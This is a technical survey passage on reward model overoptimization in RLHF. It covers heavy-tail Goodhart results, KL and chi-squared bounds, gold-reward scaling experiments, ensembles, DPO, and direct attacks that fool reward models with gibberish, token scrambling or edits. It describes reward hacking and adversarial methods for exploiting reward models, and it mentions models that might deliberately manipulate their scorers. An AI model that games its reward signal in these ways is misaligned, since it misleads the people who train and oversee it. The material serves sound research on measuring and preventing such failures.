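Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this for a much wider class of rewards in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential, meaning that e^(sx) times that chance goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive s. If reward under the reference policy is heavy-tailed and has a finite average, then for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

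For this wider class, moving a share t^(−1/2) can use too much KL divergence, so the proof moves c/t instead, where c is the desired gain. To apply the result to language models, the proof also assumes that each chosen token is appended to the text and that reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions normally hold in RLHF. The theorem doesn't require the reward model's error to be independent of quality.

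The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. "Catastrophic" means that optimization fails to raise gold reward, not that gold reward must collapse. If gold reward has light tails, a policy's gold reward must approach the reference policy's as the KL divergence between them goes to zero, even if its proxy reward goes to infinity. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that under ordinary training with a KL penalty, both reward and KL would more likely grow.

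They prove that if proxy reward is gold reward plus an independent error, gold reward and the error both have light tails, and gold reward has no upper limit, then gold reward rises without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. This can fail if the error depends on gold reward. In their counterexample, gold reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error is zero for responses whose gold reward is more than one standard deviation from the average, and random with an average of zero for the rest. The highest proxy scores then nearly all come from mediocre responses with large positive errors. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores brings average gold reward to 1, not the 0 stated in the paper, but in either case it stops improving.

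### What Kwa and colleagues found in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal except for Starling's scores on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because a real reference policy writes text.

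Sampling reveals little about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a gradient-based attack. The best result scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama would write it with a probability of only about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.019 in average reward, which is extremely little for that much divergence. The paper gives the gain as 0.026, which doesn't match the scores it lists.

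These tests suggest that the heavy-tail construction wasn't available to an optimizer of these two models, at least not through the sequences that the search found. They can't rule it out, because the highest of 30,000 normally distributed scores is typically only about 4σ above the average. Tilting reaches that level at 8 nats, and RL runs can go several times further. No real reward model is strictly heavy-tailed, since text limited to a fixed number of tokens has a highest possible score. The construction matters in practice if the scores follow a heavy-tailed curve over the range that an optimizer can reach.

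The results also don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Gold reward fell in their experiments, which light tails and independent errors would have prevented. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, so that the features a reward model overrates tend to make responses worse. This seems plausible, since reward models are known to overrate confident specifics.

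Clipping the reward, which gives it a maximum, is one remedy for heavy tails. This works when the extremes are errors, but if they are real, as with the profits of a trading system, clipping removes the incentive to pursue very large gains and avoid very large losses.

### Chi-squared divergence and coverage

Chi-squared divergence penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does. It is

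χ² = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1.

The sum is the average factor by which the optimized policy has raised the probabilities of its own responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, then gives

G ≤ s√χ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. The bound holds for any reward with a finite standard deviation, however rare or extreme its high scores. In the table of heavy-tailed rewards, the policy that cost 0.03 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 10¹², so any reasonable cap would exclude it.

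Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use chi-squared divergence in *Correlated Proxies* to guarantee an improvement in gold reward. They call a score a proxy if it correlates with gold reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and they define reward hacking as getting less gold reward than the reference policy. They prove that proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in gold reward, and that a stronger correlation requires a smaller penalty.

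A bound of this kind follows from the inequality above. Measure both rewards in their own standard deviations and let r be their correlation. The proxy then equals r times gold reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). Optimization can raise the remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so

gold gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) ].

For best-of-n, Mroueh bounds χ² by (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If proxy and gold reward have a correlation of 0.8 and proxy rewards are normally distributed, best-of-4 is guaranteed to improve gold reward by at least 0.44 standard deviations and best-of-16 by at least 0.19. Beyond 21 samples, no improvement is guaranteed. These figures are for the worst case, and if the two rewards were jointly normal, gold reward would keep rising at 0.8 times the rate of proxy reward.

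Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend measuring the divergence between the situations that two policies reach, not only between the actions they choose in each situation. A car that takes one different turn and then drives as before still ends up on different roads. In their tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF, penalizing divergence between the situations reached led to higher gold reward in all four. Chi-squared penalties were usually less sensitive than KL penalties to the choice of penalty weight. Kwa and colleagues note that measuring situations wouldn't fix the heavy-tail problem by itself, because their theorem applies to KL divergence measured either way.

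Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a closely related quantity called coverage, which equals 1 + χ². They measure a reward model's error by ε, the square root of its mean squared error on reference responses. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the reward model overrates a policy with coverage C by at most ε√C on average. They also prove that for any selection method and any attainable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the method falls short of some policy with coverage at most C by at least a quarter of ε√C. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, that shortfall is at least 0.125. No limit based on KL alone could replace ε√C, because the heavy-tailed example has a small mean squared error and an unlimited gain at almost no KL.

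Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n achieves the best possible guarantee only if n is well chosen and there is a cap on the largest increase in any response's probability, which is stricter than a cap on the average increase. Its gold reward declines if n is too large. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws samples in the same way but accepts or rejects them according to a chi-squared penalty. Extra samples neither help nor hurt beyond a point set by the penalty weight. On grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell with more samples under best-of-n, but levelled off under InferenceTimePessimism.

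Switching from KL to chi-squared can change which method looks more efficient. At a KL of 5.91 nats, a tilted normal distribution has a chi-squared divergence of about 136,000, while best-of-1,000 has at most 499. With chi-squared limited to 499, tilting would gain 2.49σ and best-of-1,000 would gain 3.24σ.

Chi-squared divergence is also harder to estimate from samples. For that tilted policy, half of the average comes from responses that the policy produces about once in 3,400 samples.

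### Why distance can't rank methods

All these results are upper limits on what a policy at a given distance could gain or lose, so they don't show that a policy farther away has worse errors. In Wahi's earlier example of three worthless responses, the policy with the larger KL divergence received less undeserved reward. Chi-squared divergence puts the two policies in the same misleading order, at 0.605 for that policy and 0.027 for the other, because it also doesn't account for which responses became more likely.

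Gold reward is constant in that example. Wahi also works through a case with five responses in which gold reward can fall. The reference policy earns a gold reward of 0.31. One of the methods is a restricted form of tilting with capped strength, intended as a rough stand-in for editing a prompt.

One reward model overrates two rare, poor responses. Unrestricted tilting raises gold reward to 0.67 before it falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting, and best-of-n reaches 0.68 before falling towards 0.10. The restricted method ends at 0.60 after moving 1.22 nats from the reference policy, and looks the safest of the three. Another reward model overrates the most common response, which is worthless. With this model, the restricted method's gold reward drops to 0.04 even though it moves only 0.44 nats. Its limited range prevents it from strongly favoring rare responses, but not common ones.

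Wahi proves that if one method can produce every policy that another can, the first method's worst possible overestimate is at least as large, which justifies ranking the two. For example, a cap of 10 nats permits every policy that a cap of 5 nats permits, so its worst case can't be better. This result doesn't rank best-of-1,000 against an RL run that stops at 5.91 nats, because neither can produce every policy that the other can. Even where the ranking applies, it compares the worst policies available, not the ones that a particular search will find.

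## Controlled experiments with a known gold reward

In these experiments, a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges, which makes it affordable to score millions of responses. With one optimization method and one family of reward models, researchers can predict the KL divergence at which gold reward will peak. The prediction doesn't carry over to other methods, because RL reaches the same gold reward at a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n.

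### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues introduced this setup. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. All the models were versions of GPT-3. A policy wrote pairs of responses to instructions, and the response with the higher gold reward counted as better. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they held back for testing.

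They then optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient algorithm that discourages large changes in a single update. Afterwards, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the reference policy's average score was zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

KL divergence is zero at the reference policy and can't be negative, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change. Gao and colleagues therefore described gold reward in terms of d = √KL, which behaves more like an ordinary distance. These curves fitted their results:

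best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

RL: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for RL, which gives the following results:

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
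| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The paper labels α/(2β) as the maximum gold score under best-of-n, but this is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.

Halving β under best-of-n doubles d at the peak and quadruples the KL divergence. For example, a peak at 2 nats would move to 8 nats, which raises the number of samples from about 19 to about 8,100. The same improvement in a reward model is therefore more than 400-fold when measured in samples.

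The shape of the curve also depends on the unit. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) summarizes the result as a roughly quadratic relationship between gold reward and the amount of optimization. This is true of best-of-n if optimization is measured by d = √KL. In nats, the same curve is α√KL − β × KL. The RL curve isn't quadratic in either unit.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. This sixtyfold increase in samples was a less severe test than it sounds, because it extended the KL divergence only from 5.9 to 10 nats, and d from 2.4 to 3.2. They tested the RL curve less rigorously, by fitting it to the low-KL part of their data and comparing it with the rest.

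The RL curve can't be right very close to the reference policy, because its slope there is infinite. If gold scores are roughly normal, the square-root bound limits the gain to about 1.4d, and the curve exceeds that limit when d is small enough. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tried replacing log d with log(1 + d). This fixes the slope, but it predicted results at high KL much worse.

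Larger proxies were more robust to optimization under both methods. In the RL fits, a single value of α worked for proxies of every size, and β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. The location of the RL peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest change in β can move it a long way. If α/β rises from 2 to 3, the peak moves from 7.4 to 54.6 nats.

### RL steps and KL penalties

In runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of RL steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. Doubling the length of such a run roughly quadruples its KL divergence, whereas doubling n in best-of-n adds only about 0.7 nats. Quadratic growth is expected if successive updates push the policy in a consistent direction. Updates in random directions would partly cancel, and KL would grow only in proportion to steps.

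Gao and colleagues also varied the weight of the KL penalty. Gold reward depended on the KL divergence a run had reached, whatever the weight. A larger penalty made gold reward level off sooner, at a point the run without a penalty would have passed through, so in this respect the penalty worked like early stopping. The penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve gold reward, so the gap between the two widened.

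The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO also implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent version of the policy, which slowed the growth of KL divergence in every run.

Measuring optimization in steps or in KL divergence can lead to different conclusions about policy size. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, partly because it started out better. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. But the larger policy diverged more slowly, so its peak came later in training, and a comparison by steps might suggest that larger policies are slower to overoptimize.

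Gao and colleagues use d to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during optimization. They assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. If k equal rounds cover a total distance d, each round covers d/k, and the total gold reward is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. This can't hold for every k, because this gain grows without limit as k increases, while the square-root bound stays fixed for a given total distance. Gao and colleagues also expect the formula to fail for very short rounds, but they don't know how short.

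### Why RL needs more KL divergence

Under RL, gold reward takes more KL divergence both to rise and to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute this to each step building on the previous one.

The mathematics of KL divergence makes the difference clearer. For any prompt, the divergence splits exactly into two parts:

KL = (KL between the distributions of proxy scores) + (average KL among responses with the same proxy score).

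Best-of-n and exponential tilting change how often each score occurs but not the relative probabilities of responses with the same score, so the last term is zero for both. An RL run can make the last term large by changing the policy's wording in ways that don't affect the score. For example, suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write "big" or "large" at each of ten places in a response. A policy that always writes "large" has moved 6.9 nats, farther than best-of-1,000, even if neither the proxy nor the gold reward has changed.

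A policy can also change in important ways while its KL divergence from the initial policy stays small. If it raises the probability of a disastrous response from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 and rescales the other probabilities proportionally, the KL divergence is only 0.37 nats. Gao and colleagues give these two reasons for not using KL to compare methods.

The extra KL divergence isn't inherent to RL. The ideal RL solution, exponential tilting, achieves at least as much proxy reward as best-of-n at the same KL. PPO did worse than best-of-n in these experiments, so its policies must have been far from the ideal. Most of the runs had no KL penalty, so their objective included no incentive to keep KL low. The runs with a penalty reached higher proxy reward at a given KL, which fits this explanation.

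### Proxy reward as a unit

Gao and colleagues suggest measuring optimization by the increase in proxy reward, since both RL and best-of-n optimize it. The gold reward curves for the two methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward than against KL, but a given proxy reward still corresponds to different gold rewards under each method. Early on, RL needs a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later reaches a higher peak gold reward.

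Proxy reward also needs a common scale. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy so that differences between scores matched the gold model's confidence in its preferences as closely as possible. After this correction, a response that scores 1 point higher than another should win the comparison about 73% of the time. Without it, a 2-point gain on one reward model could represent less optimization than a 1-point gain on another.

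A common scale still doesn't reveal how much of the gain is real. Suppose the proxy's score is gold reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. For every extra point of proxy reward, gold reward then rises on average by

variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of error).

If the variances are equal, half of any gain in the reward model's score is a gain in gold reward, however strong the optimization. Independent errors like these therefore can't explain why gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers beyond the point where extra length helps.

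Comparisons between reward models are harder still. In Wahi's five-response example, the largest overestimate of any response was 0.9 for both reward models. The restricted form of tilting reached a proxy reward of 0.79 and a gold reward of 0.60 with one model, and a proxy reward of 0.87 and a gold reward of 0.04 with the other.

Proxy reward is also difficult to use for planning. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a curve that fit it satisfactorily, and their fits consistently predicted too little proxy reward at high KL. A researcher who sets a budget in proxy reward therefore can't reliably predict how many samples or nats it will take.

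### How the amount of preference data changes the budget

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but the effect on α and β was irregular. The upper limit that Aouad and colleagues proved suggests a simpler relationship. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain in gold reward is roughly proportional to

√( min{ log M, K } ).

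Optimization can be compared to picking the best of N independent, normally distributed rewards. The best is typically about σ√(2 log N) above the average, where σ is the rewards' standard deviation. A budget of K nats lets a policy choose from about e^K responses. M comparisons limit the number of responses the policy can tell apart to a power of M. The smaller of these two limits determines the gain.

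Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget K should grow like log(pM), where p is the chance that a response is relevant to a given prompt. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. Under this rule, K increases by 2.3 nats when the number of comparisons grows tenfold, which for best-of-n means ten times as many samples.

The rule gives a rate of growth, not an exact budget. The upper limit on the gain uses log(1 + 2pM). The proof that a policy can achieve nearly as much uses log(p√(2M)), because ranking m responses by comparing every pair takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, so M comparisons can rank only about √(2M) responses this way. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.1, the two expressions give 11.0 and 4.3 nats, or about 163,000 and 210 samples. With p = 1/1,000, the proof requires at least 8 million comparisons.

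They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 test prompts, the reference policy generated 8,192 responses, enough for best-of-n up to about 8 nats. They recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n and fitted several curves of the form a + b f(M). The table shows the share of variation (R²) that each choice of f explained, with exact and with noisy labels. In the noisy data, 33.6% of labels differed from the exact ones.

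| Proxy and method | Labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, best-of-n | exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, best-of-n | noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, best-of-n | noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, tilting | exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They are much weaker evidence on whether √(log M) fits better than log M, since the two are almost linear functions of each other over this range. Even if the data followed √(log M) perfectly, a fit to log M would have an R² of about 0.998. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest.

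Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Their datasets ranged from two prompts to 1,000, so the experiment can't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts. A developer who collected many more comparisons on the same prompts might see a different curve.

The fits also concern the height of the gold reward peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the rule for setting K. Gold rewards weren't normally distributed on the four prompts the researchers examined. The distributions all had a longer tail on the low side, which makes very good responses rarer than the theory assumes.

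Aouad and colleagues didn't use RL to train any policy in the study, and they leave policy training to future work. Tilting over the 8,192 stored responses to each prompt can't raise the KL divergence above log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, and can't produce a response that the reference policy didn't write. It also avoids the drift that raised PPO's KL divergence so much. A budget of 8 nats might suit best-of-n with a given dataset but stop a PPO run long before its gold reward peaked.

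### Ensembles and a different way of measuring KL

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the five scores disagreed. The main proxies had 44 million parameters each, and the gold reward model had 7 billion.

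In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples (8.4 nats), gold reward didn't fall when the researchers used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. It did fall when they used the average score and mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. Under PPO, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which made final gold reward much lower. This would be expected if the KL penalty acts like early stopping and a large weight stops the run too soon.

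The two KL scales that Coste and colleagues used aren't comparable. For best-of-n, they used the standard formula. For PPO, they used half the average squared log ratio between the policies' probabilities, because the ordinary estimate is noisy and can be negative. That quantity is close to the KL divergence when a policy has barely changed but can differ greatly from it afterwards. If a policy always returns one response that the reference policy writes 1 time in 1,000, its KL divergence is 6.9 nats, but half the squared log ratio is 23.9.

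Most of Coste and colleagues' PPO plots stop at 150 on this scale. An average can't exceed the square root of the average square, so if the log ratios cover whole responses, a value of 150 means a true KL divergence of at most √300, or 17.3 nats. If the paper instead computes the value for each token and sums over a 256-token response, the limit is 277 nats. The paper's formula fits either interpretation. Coste and colleagues warn that their PPO and best-of-n scales differ, and the same caution applies to comparing their PPO results with those of other studies.

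Ensembles also make the number of reward model queries differ from the number of samples. Best-of-12,500 with five reward models generates 12,500 responses per prompt but requires 62,500 scores. For 1,000 prompts, the generation and scoring took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors. At the same rate, reaching the 60,000 samples that Gao and colleagues used would take around 3,400 hours and add 1.6 nats.

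Coste and colleagues found overoptimization hard to observe within 12,500 samples when the labels were accurate, so they used noisy labels to reproduce the best-of-n results of Gao and colleagues. A reward model that looks safe at 12,500 samples (8.4 nats) may still fail with more.

The two studies differ on whether a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons predicts its robustness. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss are equally robust, whatever their size or amount of training data. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies identically except for the random seed, and the one with the highest held-out loss didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small, so this doesn't rule out a broader relationship, but such small differences evidently don't predict robustness reliably.

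The two methods also exploited single reward models differently. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, best-of-n returned a short answer with an irrelevant claim about a flight from San Francisco. The PPO policy wrote a long answer that repeatedly described the airport as a major hub. Best-of-n could only choose among responses the reference policy was likely to write, while 3,000 steps of PPO could make repetition common.

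### Optimization without a separate reward model

Some training methods use preference data to adjust the policy directly. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the formula for exponential tilting and solves it for the reward. Apart from a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt, the result is

reward = w log( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where w is the KL penalty weight, π the policy and π₀ the reference policy. DPO puts this expression into the usual loss for training a reward model, so the policy acts as its own reward model. Training makes no queries to a separate scorer and draws no samples to choose between, which leaves KL divergence and training steps as the available measures of optimization pressure.

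In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven penalty weights. Instead of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

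For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, the win rates of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked after a quarter of the training data and then declined as KL kept growing. The published batch size implies that a full pass through the data took about 720 steps, so the peak came at around step 180, only 30 steps after the learning rate finished its initial increase.

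The RL curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d (the square root of KL), did about as well. The choice between KL and d mattered more here than the choice between the RL and best-of-n formulas. Neither formula can hold at very high KL, since both eventually fall without limit and a win rate can't go below zero.

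The same penalty weight led to different amounts of divergence across methods and model sizes. IPO usually reached a lower KL than DPO or SLiC. The smallest model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones and overoptimized almost immediately. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had little effect on the location of the peak, but they kept the reward model fixed. In DPO, a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model, and smaller reward models did worse in both studies.

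Rafailov and colleagues repeated the analysis with reversed KL, which averages over the reference policy's responses. They estimated it from the drop in the probability the policy assigned to the preferred summaries, which the reference policy had been trained on. Win rates again rose and then fell. The probability of the preferred summaries was falling even while the models were improving, so a decline is not by itself a sign of failure.

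Training loss is no substitute for either kind of KL. Across DPO and SLiC runs, the loss and the accuracy of the implied reward model both had little relationship with the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, where the data contains one comparison in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. The loss is lowest whenever the policy has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, regardless of the third response's probability. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3, the trained policy could match it exactly or move almost all its probability to the third response. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the KL from the reference policy is nearly 1.1 nats.

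The errors a policy exploits can also vary with its KL budget. At smaller budgets, response length explained more of the difference between the trained policy and the reference policy. Correcting for length changed the relationship between KL and win rate but didn't prevent overoptimization, and at low KL the corrected model had a lower win rate than the uncorrected one.

### What a synthetic gold reward can't show

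A synthetic gold reward lets researchers measure how far a proxy departs from another model's judgement, but not how far that judgement departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues describe the second gap as a separate source of overoptimization that their experiments leave out. It includes ordinary mistakes, such as a person choosing a response that only appears to do what they asked.

Errors that the proxy and gold models share are particularly hard to detect. If both overrate long answers, optimization will make answers longer, and gold reward will keep rising even after people start to find the answers worse. Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer, which is a realistic concern because their proxies and gold model belonged to the same model family. Using a gold model from a different family, as Aouad and colleagues did,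 makes shared errors less likely but doesn't eliminate them, because language models learn from much of the same text.

Simulated label noise only partly reproduces human error. Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of comparisons because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. Aouad and colleagues made errors more likely when two responses had similar gold rewards. In both cases, the noise is random once the gold scores are known, so more data will tend to average it out. But human errors can be systematic. If people consistently prefer confident answers, a reward model trained on a larger dataset will still learn to score those answers higher, and the estimate that K can grow with log(pM) will be too optimistic.

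The policies in these experiments were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues thought their models couldn't deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that can.

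## Direct attacks measured in edits, search steps and queries

Training a policy changes its responses to every prompt, whereas a direct attack only has to find one text that the reward model overrates. That text can be any string, even one that no language model would write. Researchers usually limit the search by capping the edits to a starting text, the queries to the reward model, or both. They can convert an edit limit into a cap on queries, but to convert either unit into KL divergence, they need to know how likely the reference policy is to write the text that the attack finds.

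### One text under two limits

Research on fooling text classifiers offers a standard way to state the problem. In *LBA* (2026), the attacker has to

maximize Q(x′, x) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and queries ≤ η.

Here x is the original text, x′ the altered text, f the label the classifier assigns, and η the query budget. The quality score Q is higher when the altered text is fluent and close to the original. This version sets a hard limit on queries, while edits only lower Q.

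A success rate is hard to interpret unless the study also reports the number of queries and the share of words changed. *PivotAttack* (2026) reports both, with budgets from 50 to 500 queries. With 100 queries against one classifier, the attack changed the label of 50.6% of the texts in a film review dataset by altering 5.1% of their words. On Yelp reviews, it succeeded 16.8% of the time and altered 1.4% of the words. Text length matters too, since 5% of a 20-word sentence is one word and 5% of a 200-word response is ten.

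A reward model returns a score instead of a label, so researchers have to define what counts as a successful attack. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reward model scores one response above another and the gold reward ranks them the other way. Their stricter definition requires a response whose proxy reward is above the reference policy's average and whose gold reward is at least 1.96 standard deviations below the policy's average gold reward. They describe this cutoff as the bottom 5% of reference responses, but for normally distributed scores it is the bottom 2.5%.

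Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, count an attack as successful if its output outscores an answer written by GPT-5. They don't need a gold reward because the output is plainly gibberish.

### Why edits don't convert to KL divergence

Suppose a policy writes exactly as the reference policy does, except that it makes one edit to every response, inserting at one point a token to which the reference policy gives a probability of one in a million. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token. Only the inserted token contributes, so the total is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Someone drawing responses from the reference policy would need about a million draws to see that token in that position.

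A policy can fully paraphrase the reference policy's responses and still have a KL divergence of exactly zero from it. This happens if the policy takes a response from the reference policy and replaces it with another wording of the same content, choosing each wording as often as the reference policy would. Nearly every word may change, but the distribution of responses stays the same. A real paraphraser would choose some wordings more often than the reference policy does, so its KL divergence would be above zero.

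| Change to every response | Edits | KL (nats) | Average draws to get a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in a random paraphrase, as described above | up to every word | 0 | 1 |
| Always use one of two equally likely synonyms | 0 or 1 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Always use one of 1,000 equally likely wordings | up to every word | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| Always insert a one-in-a-million token | 1 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

The KL divergence also depends on how often the policy makes the change. If it inserts the rare token in 1% of responses instead of all of them, the divergence falls from 13.8 nats to 0.08. A single attack text has no frequency, so it has no KL divergence until someone specifies how often a policy would write it. If the policy always writes it, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the text's probability under the reference policy. Anyone with access to that policy can calculate this in one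 pass, and it would be useful to report alongside an edit count.

Many systems never sample tokens whose probability is below some cutoff. If the reference policy works this way, the rare token has zero probability. Inserting it is still one edit, but the KL divergence is infinite and no number of draws would produce it.

KL divergence can also be measured on the wrong text. Zhang and colleagues train an attacking policy with RL and scramble its tokens with a fixed mapping before the reward model scores them. Before training, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is zero, but an ordinary reference policy would almost never produce the scrambled text.

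Strange text doesn't get a high score from the reward model just by being strange, which fits the earlier finding that distance can't rank vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues attacked an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Strings of random tokens never succeeded and scored −3.42 on average, compared with 17.48 for GPT-5's answers. Two trained attackers, each using a different mapping, scored 33.64 and 43.78 and succeeded 97.6% and 100% of the time. The second had succeeded 1.1% of the time before training.

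### How many queries an edit limit allows

An edit limit leaves a finite number of texts to try. If a text has L tokens and the vocabulary has V, the number of ways to substitute exactly k tokens is

C(L, k) × (V − 1)^k,

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of L. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, one substitution gives 200 × 49,999, or about 10 million texts. An attacker who queries all of them is certain to find any single substitution that works. If none works, the search has proved that the reward model withstands every one-token substitution in that text, which no sample of responses could prove.

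A cap on substitutions soon becomes useless as it rises, since two substitutions allow about 5 × 10¹³ texts and three allow about 1.6 × 10²⁰. The attack by Tamber and colleagues, which makes up to 131,072 queries per text, could cover 1.3% of the single substitutions and almost none of the pairs. Restricting the allowed changes increases this coverage far more than adding queries does. For example, allowing 20 synonyms for each word of a 150-word text leaves 3,000 single substitutions.

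The cap also doesn't predict how soon a search will succeed. If 1,000 of the 10 million substitutions fool the reward model, finding one by trying them in random order takes about 10,000 queries on average. If only one does, it takes about 5 million.

In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how many queries different kinds of edits need for a successful attack. Their targets were typed decision models, which answer a question with a probability, an option or a level instead of a reward. They ran their searches against a commercial model called Jev and counted an attack as successful only if it turned a correct decision into a wrong one.

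| Edit | Query budget per question | Median queries when successful | Correct decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing characters | 1,024 | 578 | 24.1% |
| Swapping in synonyms | 256 | 109 | 9.1% |
| Inserting background, an opinion or an argument | 96 | 24 | 67.5% |

Inserting a passage changes many more characters than misspelling a few words, so it has the largest edit distance of these changes, but it needs the fewest queries. A limit of ten characters would exclude the most effective attacks in the table, and most of the successful character attacks would exceed a limit of 50 queries.

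Attacks with a larger budget changed far more decisions. On the same 465 combinations of question and attack, a single proposed edit changed 13.1% of decisions and the full search changed 43.2%. Attacks that finished within the first 24 queries had already changed 29.0%.

An edit can also change which answer is correct, even when the edit distance is small. Hu and colleagues therefore had language models review the altered questions and removed those whose original answer was no longer correct. For an attack that adds almost-correct options to a multiple-choice question, the review lowered the success rate from 38.4% to 8.3%, because most of the apparent successes were questions whose answer had changed.

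### A trained attacker against text editing

Adv-RM, the method that Bukharin and colleagues developed, has no edit limit. It trains a language model to write responses that one reward model likes and another dislikes. Once a response scores above the reference policy's average on the target, the attacking policy's reward is

R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ the second reward model's score, and λ a weight of about 8 to 12. The large weight pushes the attacker towards responses that are actually bad, since it could otherwise earn a high reward with good responses that the two models merely score differently. In an experiment with a synthetic gold reward, equal weights cut the success rate from 92.9% to 16.4%.

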